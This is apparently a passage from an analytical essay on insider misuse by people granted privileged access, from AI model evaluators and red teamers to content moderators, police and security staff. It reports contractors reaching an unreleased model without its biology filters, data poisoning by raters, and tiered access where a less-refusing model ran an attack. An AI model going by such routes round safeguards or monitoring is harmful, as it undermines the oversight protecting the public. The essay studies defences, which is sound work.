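An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm anything about the group's motives or the group's access to other models.

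The source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use Mythos but can't show what it did with Mythos unobserved. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* objects that the public has only the group's word for its good behaviour. The stated reason for sticking to simple websites was to avoid detection by Anthropic, which doesn't rule out an interest in other uses.

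Anthropic's August risk report, as summarized by The Next Web, probably describes the same case. In April the company received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get credentials, then used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. The Next Web doesn't link this to Bloomberg's story, but the two weeks of access to Mythos Preview closely match the time between the announcement on 7 April and Bloomberg's report on 21 April.

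If it is the same case, Anthropic has now confirmed that contractors were responsible and had gone beyond their assigned work. The August account refers to a few contractors, whereas Bloomberg's source described one contractor and some friends from a forum.

It is unclear whether Bloomberg's source took the evaluation work to get access to unreleased models. An enthusiast might have joined the forum first and then looked for a job that offered early access, or an evaluator might have become interested in unreleased models at work and found the forum afterwards. Even if the forum came first, the person needn't have planned to break any rules. Wanting to use new models is a good reason to become an evaluator, and this person's job gave them legitimate access to some. The misuse was seeking access to others and sharing access with friends. The case suggests that the person already had the inclination,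 but there is no good evidence that they took the job with a plan to misuse it.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if 5,000 people each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of no leak would be under 1%. The access seems to have come through evaluation contractors, who were in addition to the partners' staff. With that many people involved, a leak on the first day is not a sign that the work attracts leakers.

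### False names and rented accounts

Rating platforms often verify a worker's identity only once, when the account opens. Some people then sell or rent out their verified accounts, so the person doing the tasks isn't the one the platform checked. Sellers have advertised these accounts openly on social media, and many of the buyers live in countries where the platform offers no work or pays less.

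Most of these buyers presumably want the wages, so a false identity is weak evidence of a plan to misuse access. But the same market would suit someone who does have such a plan. In the earlier model, a rented account lowers both the chance of being caught and the penalty, because the company would trace the misuse to the wrong person. Someone banned from a platform can also come back under a new name.

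North Korean IT workers do the same thing on a larger scale and for better-paid jobs. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training firm, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. The work laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 said the worker gained no access to its data.

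The deception in that case came before the job, and the malware on arrival suggests that the worker wanted more than a salary. There appears to be no public case of a North Korean worker in a red-teaming or model-evaluation job. AI may make such a case more likely, since it helps unqualified people look qualified. Plushcap's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a summary of an August 2025 Anthropic threat report, lists North Korean employment fraud among the ways criminals had used Claude.

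### Security work as the nearest older profession

For decades, computer security firms have hired people for their skill at breaking into systems. Prosecutors have recently brought two sets of cases against trusted specialists in that field.

Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. In 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged Ryan Goldberg, who managed responses to such attacks at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, who negotiated with the gangs for the firm DigitalMint. In 2023 the two men had attacked American companies using software from the BlackCat gang, in exchange for which they gave the gang a share of the proceeds. One victim, a medical device maker in Tampa, paid about $1.27 million. Both men pleaded guilty in December 2025. Prosecutors later charged another DigitalMint negotiator, Angelo Martino, whom they also accused of passing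 clients' confidential negotiating positions to the gang.

Goldberg told the FBI that one of the others had recruited him and that he wanted to get out of debt. If that's true, he probably developed the motive after he entered the profession, though a man under investigation has an obvious incentive to say someone else recruited him. Much less is publicly known about when the negotiators first had the idea. Their work would have taught them how much victims pay and how rarely the police catch anyone, so it could easily have created a temptation they didn't feel when they applied.

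These crimes also differ in how much they depended on access from the job. Martino is accused of leaking clients' positions, which he could have learned only through his job. Goldberg and Martin mainly used their expertise, and could have committed the same attacks after resigning. Similarly, a red teamer who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards still knows how after the employer closes their account.

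The second case involved Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker for about $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. Prosecutors said he had also been in charge of the company's investigation into a leak.

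Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency in the 2010s, so he had spent years close to such tools before the thefts prosecutors charged him with. He therefore probably did not enter the field to sell exploits to Russia. He could have accepted a later promotion partly for the access, but no public evidence shows that he did.

These cases can't be used to estimate a rate. The trade body ISC2 puts the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million, and a few prosecutions among that many people are compatible with almost any selection ratio. The cases do suggest a plausible way a red teamer could become corrupt, in which an honest specialist learns what the knowledge is worth and later meets a buyer or runs short of money.

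Security specialists also differ from raters in how long it takes to get the job. Someone planning to steal would have to work for years to become head of a division that builds hacking tools, but could join a rating platform in an afternoon. If people who join in order to misuse their access are common anywhere in AI testing, they seem most likely to be in the jobs that are quick to get, provided that word spreads about what the work gives access to.

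### What developers concede

Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it promises as its models become more dangerous. The policy's level 3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled staff working for a foreign government. In May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone.

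That exclusion matters most for theft of a model's weights, which would give the thief a permanent copy with no filters or logging. Contract raters and most red teamers can only send questions to a model, so they can steal far less. The employees who run Anthropic's computing systems are a bigger theft risk than the people it pays to attack its models.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, not sabotage by people. The company also rewrote its scaling policy that month. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic still fell short of that recommendation in August, when the security of its weights remained at level 3, by thezvi's account.

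The August risk report also gives a low rating to the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a model to misbehave, for example by poisoning its training data. Part of Anthropic's case is that few people would intend a catastrophe, but thezvi, who doubts the rating, points out that a person could plant a flaw for some smaller purpose and cause far more damage than they meant to. A rater who skewed answers to promote a product or a political cause would be an example, though one person's ratings are a tiny part of what a model learns from.

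Anthropic aims to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Its after-the-fact monitoring still misses some employees and some use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is. After discovering that biology filters were missing, the company also thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

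Anthropic looks bad in much of this evidence partly because it publishes more than its rivals. According to The Next Web, none of them has released anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. If another developer's contractors spent a year using its models without filters, the developer might not know, and the public might never hear about it.

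## Screening people before they get access

Some of Anthropic's vendors screened their red teamers too loosely to stop even someone who wanted to make a weapon, but a North Korean engineer passed every check KnowBe4 ran. Most screening looks at an applicant's past, so it can find people who have already been caught, but would-be misusers who haven't been caught have much the same records as everyone else.

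### What each check can find

An identity check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, and every later check depends on it. KnowBe4, for example, ran its background check on someone other than the actual applicant. But most would-be misusers can apply under their own names and pass an identity check. A single check at sign-up also doesn't stop people from renting accounts.

Checking work history exposes invented jobs and unexplained gaps. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, found in *An inspection of vetting, misconduct, and misogyny in the police service* (2022) that some forces appointed people without confirming important details on their application forms. But even a truthful work history can hide misconduct. An engineer whom Facebook fired for looking up women can honestly give the dates he worked there without revealing why he left.

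A criminal record check finds only offences that led to a record. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) estimates that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children, and states that the authorities have identified only a minority of them. The estimate is equal to about 1.5% of adults. Most of these people would pass a record check, including any who applied for a job reviewing CSAM because of that interest. Many of them would never misuse such a job, so 1.5% is not the base rate of would-be misusers. About half the men in Sullivan's study had abused a child by the age of 21 and still went on to get jobs with children.

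Unlike other employers, police forces can also search intelligence files and unproven allegations, but these searches can miss things too. The 2017 vetting of David Carrick, a Metropolitan Police officer who turned out to be one of Britain's worst sex offenders, failed to reveal an allegation of domestic abuse, according to STV News' *Two serial rapists among police officers not properly vetted*.

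References could reveal misconduct that never reached the police, but former employers often avoid saying anything critical. Some police forces told HMICFRS they had stopped asking for references because they got little more than dates of employment. London's Metropolitan Police published a review of its own hiring in January 2026, described in *Met continues drive to raise standards following historical vetting review*. It may not have taken full references for up to 17,355 applicants, and it estimated that about 250 of them, or 1.4%, would have failed the check. Volunteers' reputations serve as their references, and the Wikimedia Foundation suspected that some administrators had built theirs to get access.

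An interview is useful for following up something odd that another check has found. HMICFRS found that police vetting units rarely held interviews, even when they had turned up worrying information. An interviewer with nothing specific to ask about will learn much less, because an honest applicant and one who plans to misuse the access can both say they want to review CSAM to protect children.

A security clearance investigation goes further and checks debts, relatives, associates and national security records. It can find people whom an outsider could easily bribe or blackmail, but it is worse at finding greed or a hidden plan. Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, had presumably held a clearance in his earlier intelligence job.

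Repeat checks can catch people who change after they join. In 2022 police forces renewed ordinary vetting every ten years and vetting for sensitive posts every seven, and many of the people HMICFRS interviewed thought this was too long. Between checks, a force might not learn that another force had arrested one of its officers unless the officer reported it. The Met now compares its whole workforce with crime and intelligence databases every day, but an officer's conduct appears there only after someone has reported or arrested them.

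### Why most of the people a check flags are honest

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and eight of them want to misuse it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A check flags 60% of the would-be misusers, a generous assumption given how few of them have records, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants. On average it flags 4.8 would-be misusers and 49.6 honest applicants, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are honest. About three would-be misusers pass, and their share falls from 0.8% of applicants to 0.34% of those who pass.

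In general, let *b* be the base rate among applicants, *s* the share of would-be misusers the check flags, and *f* the share of honest people it flags. Then

misusers' share of those flagged = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

misusers' share of those who pass = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

When would-be misusers are rare, the second expression, their share of the people who pass, is close to *b* × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). With these numbers that is 0.42*b*, so the check cuts their share by a bit more than half, whether they are 1 in 100 applicants or 1 in 10,000. The first expression, their share of the people flagged, depends heavily on the base rate. If 80 of the 1,000 applicants wanted to misuse the job, they would make up about half the people flagged.

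An obvious response is to add more checks. How much that helps depends on whether the second check catches different people.

| Screening of 1,000 applicants | Honest people flagged | Would-be misusers who pass | Misusers' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| One check | 50 | 3.2 | 0.34% |
| A second, independent check | 97 | 1.3 | 0.14% |
| A second check that catches only misusers the first one caught | 97 | 3.2 | 0.36% |

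In the last row, the second check makes things slightly worse because it turns away another 47 honest people but no more would-be misusers. Real screening is probably somewhere between the last two rows. Checks of criminal records, references and work history will all miss someone who has never been caught.

### The polygraph

The same trade-off appears with polygraphs, which are designed to detect lies about past or present conduct by recording heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on them at a time when the US Department of Energy was using them to screen staff at its laboratories.

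The council worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who fail per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| To avoid false accusations | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 20 |

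With the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for the department to rely on in screening its employees.

The council expected real polygraphs to have an accuracy index below 0.90. Nearly all of the 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy tested people on a specific event, typically a mock crime, and vague questions about a whole career are harder to score. A trained spy may also be able to alter the responses the machine measures. A test with an index of 0.90, set to catch 60% of would-be misusers, would wrongly flag about 6% of honest people, which makes it slightly less accurate than the invented check above.

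Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate one to give patients who test positive. The council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. An employer who suspects that an applicant wants to misuse a moderation job also lacks one. Further investigation can show whether a conviction is really the applicant's, but no test can settle what the applicant intends to do.

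### An inspection of police vetting

The best evidence on how employers handle screening results comes from police forces in England and Wales. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect the forces' vetting after a serving officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021. A team including police vetting specialists then reviewed 725 files on people the forces had cleared.

The reviewers disagreed with the decision in 68 cases. In another 63, they might have agreed if the force had explained its decision better or properly considered ways to reduce the risk, such as closer supervision. Together, these 131 doubtful decisions were 18% of those reviewed. That is probably well above the rate for all clearances, because HMICFRS had asked forces for files on people with previous offences or other known concerns.

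In these cases, forces cleared applicants even though the checks had found problems, including criminal records, large unpaid debts, relatives linked to organised crime, and false or incomplete answers on vetting forms. More searching would therefore have done little good. HMICFRS believed that recruitment targets sometimes influenced how much risk a force accepted.

In a later review, inspectors found 13 cases of concern in 300 files, or about 4%, spread across six of the ten forces they sampled, according to Professional Security. HMICFRS's *Annex to Home Secretary's letter* concluded that forces had undoubtedly improved, although some had made too little progress on particular recommendations. The fall from 18% to 4% overstates the improvement if the later files were more typical of police recruits.

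### What happened to people who failed and got in

An employer usually doesn't learn what the people it refused would have done, but the Met accidentally provided a partial answer. In 2019 it set up a panel to reconsider vetting refusals because they disproportionately affected applicants from ethnic minorities and other under-represented groups. The panel reviewed 505 refusals and overturned 114, according to Eastern Eye's *Met Police vetting review links overturned refusals to crimes and misconduct*.

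Jamaica Observer (2026) reported that 25 of those 114 people later committed misconduct or were accused of a crime. One was Cliff Mitchell, whom the original vetting officers had rejected because he had been accused of raping a child. He joined in 2020 and was later convicted of multiple rapes.

The 25 make up 22% of the group, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 30%. That seems high enough to suggest the vetting officers were picking up real risks. The Met would need to publish the same figure for recruits who passed at the first attempt, over the same number of years, to show how much better than chance the officers were. The panel presumably chose the applicants who looked safest, so the 391 whose refusals it upheld might have done worse if hired.

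The other 89 people have no reported misconduct. If the panel hadn't intervened, the Met would have turned away more than three people without known misconduct for each one who got into trouble. Given Mitchell's crimes, many people would accept that ratio for police officers, who have power over vulnerable people, but it would be harder to defend for people who label spam.

The Met's wider review covered about 27,300 applications over the ten years to April 2023 and found that around 1,200 people who joined might have failed proper vetting. STV News reports that 131 officers and staff who had not been fully checked later committed crimes or misconduct. (The number of doubtful files in the 2022 inspection was also 131, by coincidence.) There is no matching rate for people who were fully checked, so it is unclear how many of these 131 cases better vetting would have prevented.

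These findings cover all kinds of police misconduct, including offences that needed no special access, so they are more useful for showing what happens to screening when an employer is hiring quickly. The London Assembly's *Met under 'considerable pressure' over its vetting processes* (2026) quotes the review as saying that the Met was under "considerable pressure" to meet recruitment goals. An outsourcing firm that has promised a client several hundred moderators by next month is under similar pressure, and no inspectorate reviews its vetting.

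### Whether refusals show attraction

The Metropolitan Police is unusual in having released its refusal rates. Of applicants who went through full vetting, it refused 5.2% in 2020–21, 5.4% in 2021–22, 9.3% in 2022–23, 11.4% in 2023–24 and 10.4% in 2024–25.

The Met was reversing the shortcuts it had taken while recruiting quickly, and a stricter employer will refuse more people even if the applicants stay the same. The rise in refusals therefore does not necessarily mean that policing had begun to attract twice as many unsuitable people.

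Refusal rates are a poor measure of how strongly a job attracts would-be misusers, as the earlier example shows. The check refuses 5.4% of the 1,000 applicants. If 32 of them were would-be misusers instead of eight, the refusal rate would rise only to 6.8%. If stricter rules flagged 10% of honest applicants instead of 5%, the rate would rise to 10.4% with no change in who applied. A large rise in refusals is therefore much more likely to come from stricter rules or a change in ordinary applicants than from a rise in would-be misusers.

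Screeners may refuse applicants with large debts or a brother in a gang because they may be a security risk, but neither is a sign that an applicant wants access in order to misuse it.

The Met's published refusal rates combine police officers and office staff. It could learn more by comparing the rates for officers and staff who went through the same checks, although it would have to allow for differences in age and sex.

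### Hotlines and outsourcing firms

Organisations that review CSAM have published little about whom they turn away. Hotlines usually check criminal records and assess whether candidates can cope with the material. The coping assessment protects staff from psychological harm, but it could also increase the share of would-be misusers among those hired. If it passed half the honest applicants and 90% of the would-be misusers, because they find the images less distressing, the misusers' share would rise from 0.8% of applicants to 1.4% of those who pass. An assessor should therefore look for ways of coping with distress, and not simply choose the candidates who expect to feel the least.

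In England, the check an employer can get on a moderator depends on who uses the service. Regularly moderating a service used wholly or mainly by children can count as "regulated activity" under the Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006. The employer can then get a fuller check, including a search of the list of people barred from working with children. A moderator for a general social network could see far more CSAM and not be covered by that rule. A basic check shows only unspent convictions and conditional cautions, so it would not reveal an arrest like the one alleged against the WhatsApp moderator.

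Outsourcing firms also often hire migrants, whose criminal records are harder to check. A firm can learn very little from the clean German record of a moderator in Berlin who arrived in Germany last year. It can ask for a certificate from the country the applicant left, but some countries issue them slowly or keep poor records. A firm that refuses everyone who can't produce one will exclude many honest refugees.

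### Identity-checked access to AI models

AI companies increasingly give outsiders different versions of a model depending on who they are. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes its three levels of access for computer security work.

| Version | Who gets it | What it did in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary users | Refused to write working attack code for a published software flaw |
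| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted people and organisations doing defensive work | Wrote the code, but refused to run it against a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stronger verification | Ran the attack and took information from the test system |

The last version was no cleverer than the first, since OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less.

From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection. These rules make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop an approved user from misusing an account or letting someone else use it. OpenAI also restricted the uses it approved and monitored for misuse, which suggests that it did not expect vetting to be enough.

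Trusted Access at least attaches a real name to each request. This may be the most useful thing an identity check does, because in the model of who applies, it raises both the chance of getting caught and the penalty, even for someone with a clean record.

Biology programmes have a similar design. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers a specialised biology model to vetted developers and American government partners. OpenAI has also run bounties that pay people to break its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. For its 2025 bounties, it invited testers it already trusted, reviewed applications from others, and required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. A scientific record shows that an applicant can do the work, but it can't rule out bad intent.

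### The British defence for testing AI models for CSAM

A developer has to try generating CSAM to find out whether its image model can produce it, and succeeding would be a crime. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, wrote in the letter *Crime and Policing Bill* that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced serious legal risk, so they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

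The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a secretary of state to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences when they test whether someone has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary technology could create it. The offences include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing a manual on abusing children.

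The Act doesn't limit authorisation to any type of organisation. The UK Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says authorisation is meant for organisations with a legitimate need to test, and that a minister could also authorise officials inside government. DIGIT prematurely reported that the government had approved child safety charities and technology firms as testers, when the measure was still an amendment to a bill.

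The Act does not require background checks on the people who do the testing, but ministers could make them a condition of authorisation. Ministers can also change conditions, charge fees, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition. If ministers authorise whole organisations, those organisations may do much of the screening of their own staff.

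The Home Office briefly considered misuse in its memorandum, citing the risk that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions as a reason for having the power to create new offences. In the House of Lords, Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. Baroness Doocey, an opposition peer, asked whether the bill's measures could keep up with the technology, but did not ask who might apply to become a tester.

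A tester who took images home would presumably be acting outside the authorised testing, and so would lose the defence and face the ordinary law on possessing CSAM. The fine sounds like a weak deterrent for someone with a sexual interest in children, and is more relevant to an organisation that stores images carelessly or lets too many people see them.

It is hard to say how strongly this work would attract people who want to misuse it. No other job in AI would so explicitly permit them to create the material they want. However, offenders already make CSAM at home by adapting ordinary AI models, so an authorised job would mainly give them legal cover, while placing them among colleagues and possibly logging their activity. Someone who fears the police more than an employer might still want the job.

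Ministers have had the power to make regulations since 29 June 2026, but as of early December they appear not to have made any, so no tester yet has the defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on who is authorised or on the conditions ministers set for each tester.

American federal law has no comparable scheme, as far as is publicly known. It protects online companies that handle CSAM in order to report it to NCMEC, and gives a defence to anyone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. Congress wrote neither rule for a red teamer who deliberately gets a model to produce hundreds of images. American developers can test indirectly, for example by checking separately whether a model will make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model might still refuse to combine the two,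 or might combine them in ways the separate tests miss.

Neither country yet has officially authorised private testers whose conduct anyone could study. The British scheme could eventually produce unusually good evidence, because the government will know who applied and whom it refused.

### Deterrence and its costs

Screening can also discourage people from applying, and the National Research Council thought polygraphs probably had some value for this. Even an inaccurate test can deter applicants who believe in it. If hearing about the check deters half of the eight would-be misusers in the earlier example from applying, the share of would-be misusers among the people who pass falls from 0.34% to 0.17%, the same as if the check missed half as many of them.

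The council based its view on field reports and indirect evidence, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also warned that officials who trust a test too much may relax other security measures. A record check is probably best at deterring people it would have caught anyway, because would-be misusers with clean records have less reason to worry.

Vetting may deter honest people too. If intrusive vetting drove off half the honest applicants and none of the would-be misusers, misusers would make up 0.67% of those who pass, nearly as high a share as with no screening. Some good red teamers work under pseudonyms, and a few have convictions for hacking when they were young. If Anthropic had admitted only a random tenth of the people who entered its public jailbreaking contest, it would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of excluding all four who got through every level. Real vetting would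 favour people with known skills, but also people with certain employers and nationalities.

Wrong refusals can also harm the person refused, especially if other employers learn of them. In 2022, most of the police forces HMICFRS inspected understood very little about whether their vetting decisions affected some groups more than others, or why. A moderation firm that copied police vetting could have the same problem, and it would lack a police force's access to the files behind an allegation.

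The law has been moving towards stricter police vetting. In February 2025 the High Court ruled that unproven misconduct allegations would not usually justify a vetting decision. *MPS wins legal challenge over vetting decisions* (Jacques, 2026) reports that the Met won its appeal, so forces can now consider all such allegations. This helps with people like Carrick, who was the subject of complaints long before he was convicted, but it also means that someone can lose a career over something that never happened. Constant checking of allegations is easier to justify for police officers, who can arrest people, than for contractors who rate chatbot answers for a few hours a week.

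Vetting creates a different problem when a company screens the people who will assess it. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its systems from inside. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

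Conflict-of-interest rules are reasonable, since an assessor who plans to join a competitor could take valuable secrets with them. But a developer that decides who is trustworthy can also keep out its harshest critics, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it refused someone for security reasons or to avoid criticism. A government body could do the vetting instead, as ministers would under the British testing defence. The developer would then have to admit people it hadn't chosen, and would have more reason to limit their access.

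## Limiting what a reviewer can reach and keep

No screening catches everyone, so employers also restrict what each person can open, copy and keep. These limits reduce the harm one misuser can do. They also reduce *v*, the value of access in the earlier model, which should make would-be misusers less likely to apply.

In that model's example, with a 5% monthly chance of getting caught, the job is worth $1,950 a month to a would-be misuser whose next best job is worth $1,800. If limits cut the value of the access from $300 to $100, the job is worth only $1,750, so they don't apply. Limits also reduce the harm each remaining misuser does, and the two effects multiply. If limits halve the number of misusers and cut the harm each one does by 80%, total harm falls by 90%.

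Limits on what reviewers can reach and keep deter only people who know about them, so an employer has some reason to describe them in the job advert. The limits reduce harm even when nobody knows about them, including harm by people who took the job honestly and changed later. Nobody appears to have measured either effect among moderators or red teamers. Much of the public evidence comes from companies accused of having weak limits.

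### Ring's customer videos

Ring sells internet-connected doorbells and security cameras, some for indoor use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in May 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos. For example, an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from customers' bedrooms. The complaint also alleges that until July 2017 nothing stopped employees and contractors from downloading the videos and passing them on.

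Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, some of them colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often spent an hour or more a day watching. Ring's systems didn't detect him. A co-worker noticed and told her supervisor, who at first said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that all the videos the man watched were of "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

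That September, Ring began requiring customer service agents to get a customer's consent before watching a video. The rule didn't cover engineers, who could still watch videos without asking. In January 2018, another employee watched a female colleague's recordings without her permission. Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see in February 2018, and a year later it extended the consent rule to most staff. The FTC alleges that Ring doesn't know how many other employees spied on customers before then, because it wasn't monitoring for improper access.

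Ring (2023) disputed the allegations, denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems promptly, well before the FTC's inquiry. According to the dates in the complaint, the company narrowed access several times, but about a year and a half passed between the co-worker's report and the general consent rule.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds, according to the FTC. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) runs for twenty years and allows staff and contractors to watch a private recording only with the customer's express consent or for a few listed reasons, such as a court order or an investigation of suspected crime. Ring must train these reviewers, limit their access to what the job needs, check at least once a year that they still need it, and log every viewing. It also had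 to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed for research, along with any models built from them, where technically feasible.

Reviewers must also attest that they will watch a recording only for the stated purpose. This adds little by itself, because Ring's handbook already banned misuse in 2017 and employees had signed an agreement not to misuse data. The order exempts Ring from several of these duties for staff who can reach only encrypted recordings and have no key, and so can't watch them.

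### Tying access to an assigned case

The Ring employee could search everyone's videos for what he wanted. Case-tied access lets a moderator open only the reported message, the messages around it and the account details needed for a decision, and it ends when the moderator closes the case. It would have stopped most of the Facebook engineers who looked up women, because nobody had assigned them those women's accounts.

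The main drawback is that reviewers lose context. A remark that looks like a joke may turn out to be a threat when read with the previous month's messages, and an investigator tracing a child abuse network has to follow links to accounts that nobody has reported. A strict version of the rule would have prevented Ralph Spencer's search through closed AOL accounts, for example. Companies can let staff request more context, but each request takes time, and a moderator with 500 reports a week may decide without it.

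Letting reviewers see only the data for their own cases does little good if they can pick those cases. Random assignment removes the choice. If a platform has 1,000 moderators and users report a particular woman's account twice a year, a moderator who wants to read her messages has about a 0.2% chance in any year of being assigned one of those reports.

Random assignment is weaker against someone who would be satisfied with any abuse image. If 1% of reports contain one, a moderator handling 500 reports a week will still see about five, compared with the 500 he could see by working only on the worst queue, as the WhatsApp moderator who was allegedly arrested reportedly chose to do.

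But reviewing child sexual abuse material takes training, so platforms have good reasons not to spread it evenly among reviewers. The Star's *TikTok’s moderators still review child abuse despite vow to exit* (2023) describes an office in Tunis where an AI system sorted videos into queues so that better-trained staff saw the most offensive ones. An employer can still assign cases at random within the trained group and choose who joins it instead of taking whoever asks.

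Random assignment also conflicts with policies like FanBase's, which let staff avoid material that distressed them. One compromise is to let moderators opt out of a type of content but never opt in. If many opt out, though, the rest see more of it, and someone who wants to misuse the job is unlikely to opt out.

### Keeping images off the screen and in the room

Software can compare a reported image's hash with those of known abuse images and remove a match before any moderator sees it. This protects the child in the picture from another viewing and spares moderators from seeing it. The software can't recognise a new image, so a person may still have to look at the cases where a child is in danger now.

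Removing human reviewers entirely can also cause legal trouble. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police should have got a warrant before opening email attachments that Google had reported, because Google had matched their hashes to known images without anyone there looking at the attachments. A company that wants police to act quickly therefore has a reason to keep a human reviewer even for known images.

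When a reviewer does have to look at an image, the software can blur it or remove the colour, and let the reviewer uncover only the part that matters. Blurring could improve the mix of applicants. If it reduced the distress in the earlier example from the equivalent of $400 a month to $150, the job would be worth $1,850 to an honest person, who would now apply. A would-be misuser who wants the images would find the job less attractive.

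Blurring can hide details that show a child's age or where an abuser took the picture, so reviewers need to be able to remove it. It therefore does more to prevent accidental exposure than deliberate viewing.

Restricted rooms are meant to stop reviewers from copying what they see. The Star reported that some moderators in the Tunis office worked in one. A former manager told Forbes in 2022 that Teleperformance's office in El Paso, Texas, was paperless and that a moderator caught with a phone there would automatically lose the job. Blocking downloads and screenshots guards against copies made on the computer, and banning phones guards against photographs of the screen, but a reviewer can still remember a name and address.

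These rooms also make the jobs harder to fill. They rule out working from home, which excludes some people with disabilities or small children, and they can make honest staff feel like suspects. When El Paso's moderators started working from home during the pandemic, the phone rule became much harder to enforce.

### The training file at TikTok's contractor

Forbes' 2022 investigation was mainly about a spreadsheet called "Daily Required Reading", or DRR. Former moderators said Teleperformance used it to teach recruits how to label material that TikTok had removed. It allegedly contained thousands of examples, including hundreds of images of children who were naked or being abused. Whitney Turner, who worked in El Paso, estimated that pictures, videos and descriptions of child abuse made up about a quarter of it.

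Hundreds of people at the two companies could reportedly open the abuse material, though some moderators in unrelated roles couldn't. One former moderator said remote staff could open the spreadsheet at home, where someone could film the screen. Turner reported the file to the FBI and met an agent.

Teleperformance told Forbes that it didn't use videos of explicit child abuse in training or store such material in its "calibration tools", but wouldn't explain what those tools were. TikTok said its training materials had strict access controls and contained no visual examples of CSAM, though it conceded that outside firms might have their own processes. TikTok also said it lacked the details to confirm that the spreadsheet existed. Teleperformance said an internal audit had found no evidence that CSAM images were used in training or accessed, according to TBIJ's *Class action suit launched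 over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023).

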